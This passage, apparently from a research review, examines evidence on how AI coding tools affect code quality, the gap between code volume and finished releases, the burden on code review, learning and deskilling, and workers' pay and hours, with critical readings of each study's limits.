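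Complicated code may have slowed later work, since projects tended to add less code after their complexity rose. But He and colleagues estimate that complexity would have to increase roughly threefold to cancel Cursor's benefit, far more than the 42% increase they found. They think many developers probably got frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it. Projects did produce more code in the months when their developers were still adjusting Cursor's settings, and so were presumably still using it.

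The projects were mostly small, and half had three contributors or fewer. A company that requires thorough reviews might catch more of the problems. The comparison projects could have been using other AI tools, so the study measures the effect of adopting Cursor rather than the effect of using any AI. The data end in August 2025, when coding agents were much weaker than they are now.

Borg and colleagues' experiment is reassuring about a single handover, but it could easily have missed a modest effect. With 75 people in the second stage, it had about a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. The second group received only solutions that had passed a set of tests, so the experiment provides little evidence about code that was wrong. Several participants found the task too easy.

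In the first stage, the median time was 31% shorter for programmers with AI. Almost all of them already liked working with AI, so the comparison isn't random. It still suggests that they saved time without leaving a lot of hidden work for whoever handled the code next.

The two studies may both be right. A single new feature leaves little room for complexity to build up, whereas a project that adds a lot of AI-written code for months can become much harder to understand. How much this matters depends on whether a person or an AI maintains the code. Borg and colleagues had the second group work without AI, but most programmers would now use it for maintenance too. An agent might cope with complicated code better than a person would, or might make it more complicated still. An experiment in which ten or twenty programmers worked on the same program in turn, with and without AI, would give a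 much better answer than either study.

### Counting bugs

Warnings and complexity are only indirect signs of problems in code, because a warning can be a false alarm and complicated code can work perfectly. Neither study counted bugs in the finished program, which users care about more.

Some software vendors, including Faros AI, count bugs per developer. *Vibe Coding* reports signs of falling code quality in large-scale data of this kind, but it places vendors' publications in its lowest category of evidence and notes their commercial interest.

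Bugs per developer is also a misleading measure of code quality when AI changes how much code people write. If a programmer writes twice as much code with the same number of bugs per line, her bug count doubles even though her code is no worse. To separate quality from quantity, a vendor would also have to report bugs per line or per feature, and compare similar teams with and without AI. Somebody still has to deal with the extra bugs, though, even if the code is equally good line for line.

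## Does more AI-written code become more finished software?

AI has led to more finished software, but the increase is much smaller than the increase in code. Programmers who use the newest tools change many times more lines of code than before but release only about 30% more versions of their programs. People still have to review, combine and test the extra code, and several studies suggest that work piles up at the review stage.

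### From lines of code to releases

A change to a program passes through several stages. A programmer edits lines in one or more files and saves related edits together as a commit. One or more commits make up a pull request, which a colleague reviews. From time to time the project's owners publish a release, a numbered version that people can install.

Demirer and colleagues measured activity at each stage in public projects on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code. The table shows the average increase five to seven months after developers adopted each kind of tool.

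| Measure | Autocomplete | Agents the programmer supervises | Agents working alone | All three added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not applicable | 30% |

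Demirer and colleagues round the totals to 180% for commits, 50% for projects and 30% for releases. The totals combine different groups of developers, since the autocomplete figures come from those who subscribed in 2022 and the agent figures from those who adopted agents in 2025. There is no release figure for agents working alone because they can't publish releases.

Lines of code exaggerate the gain because AI tends to write wordier code than people do, but that doesn't explain why releases rose much less than commits. The average number of lines per commit did not fall, so developers splitting their work into smaller commits doesn't explain it either.

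The figures for releases are the least certain. They cover only developers who had published a release in the 11 weeks before adopting the tool, which excludes most of the sample. They also differ between products, with releases rising by 29% among Claude Code users but hardly at all among users of GitHub's supervised agent or OpenAI's Codex. Claude Code's users may have been more skilled to begin with.

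Newer models may have increased the gains. Among people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the effect on commits rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model in November 2025.

### The weak-link model

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a weak-link model. Each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of the other. A bakery that makes ten times as much dough but has the same oven won't bake ten times as much bread.

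The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25 for AI output and human effort. If human effort became 10% more expensive relative to AI output, a firm minimizing its costs would use only about 2.5% more AI output per unit of human effort. At an elasticity of zero, the firm would need the two in fixed proportions. At 1 or above, adding AI output could raise production without limit, even with no extra human effort.

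Take a single stage in which AI-made input A and human effort H have equal weight:

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent is (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3, where 0.25 is the elasticity. At the start, A, H and output Y are all 1. If A rises to 2.8, matching the increase in commits, and H stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even an unlimited supply of A would raise output by only 26% from its starting level. With A at 2.8, doubling it adds about 1% to output, while 10% more human effort adds more than 9%.

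This example only illustrates the idea and is not the paper's estimate, which involves several stages and unequal weights. Demirer and colleagues fitted their model to the autocomplete results, because autocomplete helps only with writing code and any later gain must have passed through the other stages. The best fit gave the previous stage's output a weight of 0.75 and human effort 0.25. Starting from the 228% increase in lines of code, these values produce the following gains:

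| Stage | Gain in the model | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| Files changed | 54% | 51% |
| Commits | 30% | 36% |
| Pull requests | 19% | 11% |
| Projects worked on | 13% | 14% |
| Releases | 9% | 10% |

With the same values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by less than 10%. Autocomplete had therefore already produced nearly all the extra releases that faster code-writing alone could bring. Supervised agents raised releases by 20%. In the model, this is possible only if they also help at later stages, for example by summarising changes for reviewers.

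The close fit is weak evidence for the model, because Demirer and colleagues chose two values to match only five measurements. They also assumed that the elasticity and weights are the same at every stage and that human effort at each stage stays fixed. In practice, programmers who save time writing code can spend some of it reviewing. Demirer and colleagues call the exercise suggestive.

Human bottlenecks may not explain the whole pattern. Programmers write some code as an experiment and never intend to release it. A team that publishes once a month may put twice as much into each release without releasing more often, and a count of releases would not show that gain.

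### More apps, but no more use

The extra code has reached the app stores. New apps in Apple's store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. On Google Play, the monthly number of new apps recovered from 42,000 to about 60,000 after a long decline. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. There was no acceleration on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

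Total use of new apps did not rise in any of these markets. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The totals were roughly stable for Apple and Android apps and kept falling for Chrome extensions. During 2025, the share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

Demirer and colleagues seem to go too far in concluding that the additional apps brought users little benefit, even in helping them find apps that suited them better. If the number of new Apple apps rose from 40,000 to 80,000 a month while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number reaching ten ratings would still rise from 8,400 to 11,200. Some people may therefore have switched to an app they preferred, which would not raise total use. An app built for a family or a small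 shop can also be useful without getting a rating.

Still, nothing in the app stores so far suggests a benefit to users anywhere near as large as the increase in code.

### What happened inside firms

Most commercial software never appears in a public project or an app store. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied how 718 firms make it, using data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The data cover about 300 million events from January 2021 to March 2026, including code changes, assigned tasks and meetings. They used a difference-in-differences comparison based on when each firm adopted AI tools.

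After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. To measure finished work, Chen and Stratton counted the tasks and larger projects that teams marked as complete. Both counts rose slightly, but the increases could be due to chance, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. The tasks didn't seem to get bigger, judging by a program that predicted how long each would take an engineer.

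The 12% is an upper limit on the rise in completed work, so the true rise could be 8% or zero. The gap is also smaller than it looks, because the 30% refers to lines of code, the measure that AI inflates most. If completed work rose by 8% while commits rose by 20%, firms were turning a fair part of the extra coding into finished work.

These coding gains are much smaller than those on GitHub. Chen and Stratton measured the average effect on a whole firm, including employees who hardly used the tools, whereas Demirer and colleagues followed individuals who had started using them.

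Chen and Stratton attribute the missing output from agents to code review. Reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a similar result from 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) points out that studies disagree about the size of AI-written pull requests, how often projects accept them and how much effort they take to review. Many of these studies use the same dataset but get opposite results because they pick different agents and projects.

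The gap may have causes other than slow review. In a post about an early version of the research, Jellyfish suggests that engineers may spend the time they save on more testing or on repairing old code, which is useful but doesn't complete more features. Firms may also have used AI mainly for low-risk work, or the benefits may take longer to appear.

Firms may instead have completed the same amount of work with fewer people. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment and could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff. Their estimate for engineers is less precise, so they could not rule out a fall of up to 13.8%.

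### An early sign in 2021

In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) also looked for a growing burden on reviewers, using data from before agents existed. They studied the first preview of GitHub's Copilot, which a limited group received in June 2021. It officially supported five languages, including Python and JavaScript. They compared contributors to Microsoft's open-source projects who used those languages with contributors who used others, such as Java and C.

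After the Copilot preview began, core developers, the quarter who had made the most commits before it, reviewed 6.5% more pull requests and made 19% fewer commits. The least active quarter made 43.5% more commits. Pull requests also needed slightly more rework, with 2.4% more follow-up commits after submission. Xu and colleagues argue that Copilot helped less experienced people write more code, which left experts with more code to check and less time to write their own.

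The numbers only partly support this explanation. By Xu and colleagues' own calculation, a core developer did about 10 more reviews a year and made 164 fewer commits. The extra reviews can explain most of the fall in commits only if a review takes as long as 16 commits.

Some of the fall may be regression to the mean, because Xu and colleagues sorted people by how many commits they had made before the preview. Comparing core developers in supported languages with those in other languages would remove this problem, but the published equations don't make clear whether they did this. They also couldn't see who was using Copilot. Their study is an early sign that more code can mean more work for experts, but it can't show how much work today's agents create for them.

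### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company encouraged staff to use AI and paid for it without a spending limit. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

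The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target after ten months. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers didn't raise the count by splitting up their work. They worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.

AI probably caused much, but not necessarily all, of the increase. He and colleagues estimate from a difference-in-differences comparison that AI made developers about 1.5 times as productive by this measure. Other methods gave smaller estimates. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 and affected everyone at once, so He and colleagues can't tell how much of it was due to AI developments such as better models or automated reviewers.

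Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% increase could be due to chance. By April 2026, the company was spending $856 a month per developer on Claude Code, or about $19 per pull request.

The company's total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The company handled much of the extra load with AI reviewers. The share of pull requests with an automated review rose from 19% to 84%, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

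These percentages don't show the increase in human work. The table applies them to the growth in the number of pull requests, starting from 100.

| What human reviewers did | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote at least one comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review | 11 | 99 |
| Total pull requests | 100 | 310 |

By this rough calculation, people commented on about two-thirds more pull requests. But the number that nobody reviewed increased ninefold, and silent approvals nearly tripled. A reviewer may approve silently after reading the code carefully and finding nothing wrong, or without reading it at all. As with workslop, an author who submits code without checking it saves time by leaving the checking to a colleague. If the colleague doesn't check it either, any errors are left for users.

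Human review didn't become faster. Before AI use took off, the slowest tenth of pull requests that people commented on took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. Overall merge times fell again only because more changes skipped human review.

AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review than other pull requests of similar size by the same author. But they didn't go through more rounds of revision, unlike the AI-assisted changes that Chen and Stratton studied.

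### What flat revert rates can show

The company's code quality did not obviously collapse despite the reduced human review. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, usually because it caused a problem, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, authors were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same project.

This is good evidence against a sudden increase in badly broken code. If the AI reviewers had approved many changes that immediately broke the product, engineers would have had to revert them, and the revert rate would probably have risen.

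But the number of problems can grow even when the rate stays flat. At a 1% revert rate, engineers revert 10 out of 1,000 changes and 31 out of 3,100. At the level of AI use in April 2026, He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer had risen 1.4-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests.

Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, faster than other work. AI-written code may have contained more bugs, or AI may have helped developers work through a backlog of old bugs, which would improve the product. He and colleagues had no records of when each bug first appeared, so they can't tell which happened.

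Reverts also miss many kinds of poor quality. Engineers often repair a faulty change by adding another one, especially when AI makes repairs easy. A security hole may go unnoticed for years. Code can also work correctly but be hard to change later, as in the open-source projects that became more complicated after adopting Cursor. And if nobody reads a change closely, its faults are less likely to be noticed.

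The company could learn more by counting service failures and customer-reported bugs, and by commissioning a blind audit of old pull requests, some reviewed by a person and some not.

### Is review a lasting limit?

Some companies are trying to remove human review. StrongDM, a software company, tells its coding agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans" (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*). By contrast, guidelines from Debian, which maintains a widely used operating system, and OWASP, a security organisation, require a person to review every pull request.

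The bottleneck will probably move. Autocomplete helped only with writing code, while agents working alone now increase pull requests more than they increase commits. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as tools take over later stages. At the company with the doubling target, the share of pull requests reviewed automatically rose from a minority to a majority in less than a year, and reverts did not become more common.

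Automated review hasn't yet relieved human reviewers. Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company in mid-2026. Those who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests. The most overloaded reviewers may have been the most likely to try it, which could hide a benefit. Automated reviewers may also focus on the easier part of the job. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* cites research in which reviews of agents' pull requests dealt more with style than with deeper problems.

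Human reviewers' work is also changing. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 71% of developers said their reviewing had shifted towards larger questions, such as a change's design and purpose, while 14% disagreed. More than half said they spent more effort checking that a pull request solved the right problem. An AI reviewer can find an error in a discount calculation, but it may lack the information that the sales team cancelled the discount last week.

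Line-by-line checking therefore looks like a temporary limit, at least for routine changes. People will probably be needed for longer to decide whether a change is worth making, because the necessary information is often not in the code. Companies can make this easier by recording more of that information where AI tools can use it, one of the measures developers in the survey found most helpful. The developers also recommended moving work back to whoever wrote the change, for example by having them respond to an AI review before asking a colleague for one.

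Accountability is a different kind of limit. A bank may want a named person to approve changes to its payment system even if an AI reviewer makes fewer mistakes. Better models won't automatically change that rule, but the bank could decide to apply it only to its riskiest code.

A company could test how much human review still adds by randomly sending some low-risk pull requests to an AI reviewer alone and others to an AI and a person. It would then compare the defects in each group over the following year. None of the studies here did this, so they show that companies can merge a lot of code with less human review, but not how much quality they lose.

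Even if review were faster, people would still have other work to do. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood reports that Demirer suggests companies form smaller teams and move staff to later stages, such as merging, releasing and maintaining software. Developers also have to find out what users want and persuade them to try the result. App stores already contain many more new programs than before, but the total time people have to use them has not grown.

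## Does working with AI build or erode the skill needed to check it?

The effect of AI on skill depends largely on how people use it. Novices who let it do the work tend to learn less, while people who use it to understand the work often learn more than they would without it. The evidence that experienced professionals lose skills by using AI is weak and conflicting, and no experiment has followed beginners long enough to see whether they become experts.

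The worry is that today's experts can check AI output, but too few people will be able to replace them. This follows if checking requires expertise, people gain that expertise by doing the work, and AI now does much of the work. Cline (2026), an AI governance attorney, applies this argument to law, where junior lawyers learn by drafting, researching and analysing. Cline objects that studies of legal AI treat the lawyer's competence as fixed and don't examine whether lawyers will stay good enough to supervise the tools.

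The first step has reasonable support, since advanced programmers caught far more hidden defects than beginners. The second is less certain because people also learn from explanations and good examples, which AI can provide. The third is clearly true of programming but less clearly true of many other jobs.

People who can check AI output could become scarce because novices learn more slowly, experts lose skill, or employers offer fewer junior jobs. People often treat these as one claim, but the evidence for each is different.

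### Do novices learn less?

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how programmers learn a new tool on the job. The 52 participants were mostly junior software engineers, according to Anthropic's published summary of the experiment. All regularly used the programming language Python but didn't know Trio, a package of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, and one group had a chat assistant that could write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

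The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without it averaged 67%. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the higher score, though Anthropic describes it as "17% lower". People with AI finished about two minutes sooner, which could be due to chance. The score gap was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors, the skill that matters most for checking. Programmers without AI made more errors during the task and probably learned from fixing them.

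In the experiment, AI users weren't slower on average, and about half of them learned roughly as much as people without AI. The blogger Sean Goedecke notes in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that people were nevertheless treating the experiment as proof that AI makes its users slower and dumber.

| How participants used AI | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
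| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Left everything to AI | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with one or two questions, then left all the coding to AI | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked AI to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 69% on the quiz, and the other twelve about 33%. The first twelve took no longer on average, so learning more didn't necessarily take extra time. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked good questions may have been more capable or more interested to begin with. The quiz also came minutes after the task, so we don't know whether the gap would have closed or grown by the third or fourth project with Trio.

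Using AI may also make people less willing to keep trying. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three online experiments with 1,222 people. Some participants had a GPT-5-based assistant that already had the answer to each problem. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone had to solve three more problems alone.

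| Experiment | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved version | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants with AI could reach three by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 26% of the people without AI and only 3% of those with it. The second experiment tested participants before the AI was available, and the gap in correct answers between the groups was 6 points, down from 17 in the first. The difference in how often the two groups skipped problems in the second experiment could be due to chance.

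In that second experiment, 61% of AI users mostly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. The groups had done similarly well on the first test, so differences in initial ability probably don't explain the whole gap.

These results are weak evidence of lasting harm. The sessions took about 15 minutes, the final problems came immediately after the AI was removed, and participants earned nothing extra for right answers. Some may have been annoyed at losing the tool. People without AI had also just practised on all the earlier problems, so the gap may reflect missed practice rather than a loss of existing ability. Missed practice would still matter in a job where someone is supposed to be learning.

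Skill loss can also be hard for a manager to notice. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) gave people logic puzzles before, during and after a period with AI. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, and predictions based on their assisted results overestimated how well they would do alone. A junior employee's good AI-assisted reports are therefore weak evidence that the employee could find the mistakes in someone else's.

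### Learning as the goal

AI looks more useful when people set out to learn rather than finish a task. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineers, to study large language models for at least three hours a day over three days. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the other could use anything except large language models. In the exam afterwards, students who had studied with ChatGPT averaged 56% of the points, and the others averaged 48%.

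The comparison covers only students who finished, and 20 dropped out of the group without ChatGPT and 9 from the other groups. The true advantage of ChatGPT was larger than measured if the weakest students left, but smaller if busy, capable students left. The subject also favoured ChatGPT, since students were using a language model to learn about language models.

Students who were good at writing prompts and at filtering and checking the answers gained significantly more from ChatGPT than other students, but those with high grades or more prior knowledge did not. Anand and Idan call this ability "AI interaction competence". The finding is hard to interpret because their paper says in one place that students assessed their own competence and in another that it was inferred from their behaviour.

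Beginners who received a list of topics and a recommended order scored 45%, compared with 38% for beginners who had only ChatGPT. The list seemed to help those who were bad at using AI the most. Both results were borderline significant. An extra hour of study a day made no difference. If the pattern is real, beginners need somebody who knows the subject to tell them what to ask about.

Contractor and Reyes tested whether such gains last. A week after 35 minutes of study, students who had been allowed AI still scored 3.9 percentage points higher on a test without it, and their unaided essays were somewhat better too. Students who had used AI to explain things kept most of their advantage. Those who had it write for them, probably only about seven people, submitted much better essays in the first session but had lost their advantage a week later.

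Other experiments strengthen the evidence that asking AI for explanations differs from delegating work to it, because they randomly assigned people to different ways of using the same tool. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments. In four, steering learners away from simply taking answers raised their later test scores. In 14 other experiments on AI and learning, the average effect was a gain of 0.19 standard deviations. There is therefore fairly good evidence that delegating work to AI slows learning, at least over hours or days, but AI doesn't slow learning in general.

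Much less is known about the effects on skill over months or years. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) tracked 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 and looked for a practice style associated with AI. It links a stronger version of that style to slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those connected to elite competitions. The elite group may use AI to practise better, or they might have improved anyway. Studies of learning also tend to involve students. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found only ten studies on learning to program, and all the participants were in school or at university.

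### Do experts lose skill?

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 examinations. In late 2021 the centres introduced image-recognition software (not generative AI) that marks possible growths on the screen. The date of an examination determined whether the software was used, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

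In the three months before the AI software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors may have become less watchful because they had got used to the software pointing things out.

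But nobody assigned the centres at random to get AI, and they all introduced it within three weeks of each other. Without a comparison group of centres that carried on without AI, anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. For example, Poland's screening programme stopped on January 1, 2022. This freed capacity for patients from the waiting list, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The result held after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for every difference between patients. The rate also fell most at the centres where it had been highest, as regression to the mean would predict.

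The examinations with AI give another reason to doubt that doctors lost skill. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients examined with AI, more than without AI in the same months but less than the 28.4% before the software arrived. A loss of skill could explain this drop only if it also affected work with the software on. A change in the patients would explain the falls both with and without AI. After adjustment, the difference between 25.3% and 28.4% could also be due to chance.

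In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that when software reliably takes over one part of the job, doctors may shift their attention to the others. This could be a sensible use of their time, but it becomes dangerous when the software fails. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors called the study "hypothesis-generating" and asked for proper trials.

A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before the AI period and 27.2% after it. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3%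 without it. After adjustment, their final rate was no better than their starting rate, so they seem neither to have lost skill nor to have learned much.

Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so a temporary drop in alertness could have appeared in the Polish study but passed before the Norwegian measurements. The Norwegian trial also doesn't rule out a substantial loss, because its confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study.

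The longest study, by Okumura and colleagues, lasted three years. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), it found no decline in unaided detection at a single centre, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better. However, some of the researchers had helped develop the software, and doctors may improve over three years with or without it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost clinical skill in only one study, the Polish one. Because that study was uncontrolled, it justifies running trials but doesn't establish that AI makes experts worse.

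### Professionals who learned from AI

Some workers use what they learn from AI when they work without it. Customer support agents kept some of their extra speed when their assistant was down. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found that adults with less education also kept part of their gain on a follow-up exercise without AI. But they did the exercise immediately afterwards, and it didn't test the same skills on a new task, so the study avoids calling this learning.

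A trial with patent lawyers gives stronger evidence because it was randomized and lasted three months. The newsletter The Signal reports that Autor and co-authors studied 133 lawyers at 11 American firms. When everyone worked without AI at the end, the work of those who had used it was better by 0.32 standard deviations on average, and by 0.45 among senior lawyers. Junior lawyers produced both more good work and more poor work, and Contractor and Reyes report that they did not improve as a group.

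The result is encouraging for experts, but some of what the lawyers learned may have come from training rather than from using the AI. The trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), shows that lawyers in the AI group also received training in how to use the tool for patent work.

The juniors' result is more worrying for the supply of future checkers, because they gained most while they had the tool but kept least once it was gone. Senior lawyers can probably tell why a suggested change is better and remember it, while juniors may only be able to accept the change. This fits Anand and Idan's finding that people who were good at judging AI answers learned most from them. If so, AI helps people learn when they already know the basics, and novices still have to learn those basics elsewhere.

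Using AI early on doesn't have to prevent people from building the skill needed to check it. In the Minnesota trial, early AI use did not reduce law students' later understanding of the legal principles, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*. A firm could likewise let juniors gather material with AI but have them write the analysis themselves.

### Will there be enough places to learn?

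People would still need jobs in which to become experts, even if AI were an excellent teacher. Suppose a profession has 100 senior checkers and four retire each year. Eight juniors start each year, and half of them become senior after five years, so the number of seniors stays at 100. If employers start hiring only four juniors a year, the number of seniors holds steady for five years, because the juniors already in training still move up. After that, the profession loses two seniors a year, leaving 90 ten years after the hiring cut.

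The same thing happens if employers still hire eight juniors but only a quarter of them learn enough to become senior. Better training would help in this case, but in the first there would be too few people to train. Each employer also has a reason to leave the training to others, since a junior who becomes a good checker can leave for a competitor.

The evidence here that AI has caused a loss of junior posts is the weakest of all. The Signal cites a count in which only 1% of 379 job advertisements in corporate training were for juniors. The count covers one field at one time, with no figure from before AI, so it can't show a decline. The study of 718 software-producing firms found no significant change in total employment after they adopted agents, but the total could stay stable while firms employed fewer juniors and more seniors. A fall in junior hiring could also have other causes, such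 as high interest rates or too much hiring a few years earlier.

Data on how people use AI won't show conclusively whether the juniors who do get jobs are learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that it is much easier to see people using existing skills in such data than to see them acquiring new ones.

Employers could find out whether AI builds or erodes their staff's checking skills by regularly giving them work without it. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice with the software off, and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it. For juniors, a firm could randomly vary how much of the first two years' work they do unaided, then test everyone on finding planted errors in AI output. Such a trial would reduce productivity somewhat at first. It would also have to allow for improvements in AI, because by the time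 the juniors finish, software may reliably do checks that seemed to require human skill when they started.

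## Are workers better off?

AI has probably made work slightly easier and more pleasant for the average user, but it hasn't clearly raised pay or shortened the working week. People who supervise a lot of AI output report more fatigue than other users, and some people take on so much extra work with AI that their days become longer or harder. The best data on pay end in December 2024, before agents became common at work, so today's effects may be larger.

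### Pay and recorded hours

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links survey answers from about 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces to official records of their earnings. The workers, surveyed in late 2024, were in 11 occupations where chatbots can save time, such as accounting, teaching, office work and software development. The paper uses difference-in-differences to compare how chatbot users' and non-users' earnings and hours changed after the launch of ChatGPT.

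Humlum and Vestergaard found that two years after ChatGPT's launch, using a chatbot had made no measurable difference to workers' earnings or recorded hours. Their estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2%. They also found no change among people who used chatbots every day or who said they saved more than an hour a day. Users whose employers encouraged AI earned about 9% more than similar non-users, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT launched.

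The 2% limit doesn't rule out that workers received part of the gain. An earlier version of the paper, Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), put the average time saved at 3%. If employers had passed the full gain on to workers, pay would have risen by about 3%, and the records would have shown it. The records might not have shown a rise of 1.5%, but a rise of that size seems unlikely because 97.7% of users said chatbots hadn't affected their earnings.

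Comparing users with non-users would also miss any effect the two groups share, such as lower pay for all accountants. Humlum and Vestergaard found no sign of such an effect. The 11 occupations' share of all Danish earnings and hours stayed stable at 20%, and 99.5% of non-users said chatbots hadn't affected their pay.

Danish workers who used chatbots were more likely than non-users to have moved into a new occupation, and the users who moved saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other workers' did. Much of that growth may be unrelated to AI, because people often change occupation to earn more. Comparing these users with non-users who also switched would show whether chatbots helped.

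American studies of whole occupations are slightly more encouraging about pay. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) found that earnings rose in occupations more exposed to AI, meaning those where AI could do or assist with more of the work. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) also links exposure to a rise in real hourly pay of about 2% over three years, but the rise disappears under some reasonable changes of method. Neither result shows that the people who used AI were the ones who earned more.

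### Jobs for younger workers

Stable pay doesn't help people who can't get hired. In Denmark, the share of early-career workers fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024, from a base of roughly 8%. The share did not fall more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that adoption could explain at most 0.14 points of the fall, or less than a quarter. This comparison would miss firms that had not yet adopted AI but stopped hiring juniors because they expected it to replace them.

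Evidence from other countries is more worrying but more disputed. Merola and colleagues cite an American study that found a 16% relative decline in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Critics reply that the decline began before ChatGPT and coincided with rising interest rates. A British study found that firms highly exposed to AI cut junior posts, but it used LinkedIn data, which probably over-represents professionals.

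### Where did the saved time go?

Danish workers who used chatbots mostly spent the time they saved on more work. About 85% said they moved some of that time to other tasks, and about 30% said they spent more time on the same task. Fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure.

The Korean survey points more towards leisure. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026), the share of work time that AI users spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points, or about half an hour in a 40-hour week. Suh and Oh call leisure the main use of the saved time, but half an hour is about a third of what users saved.

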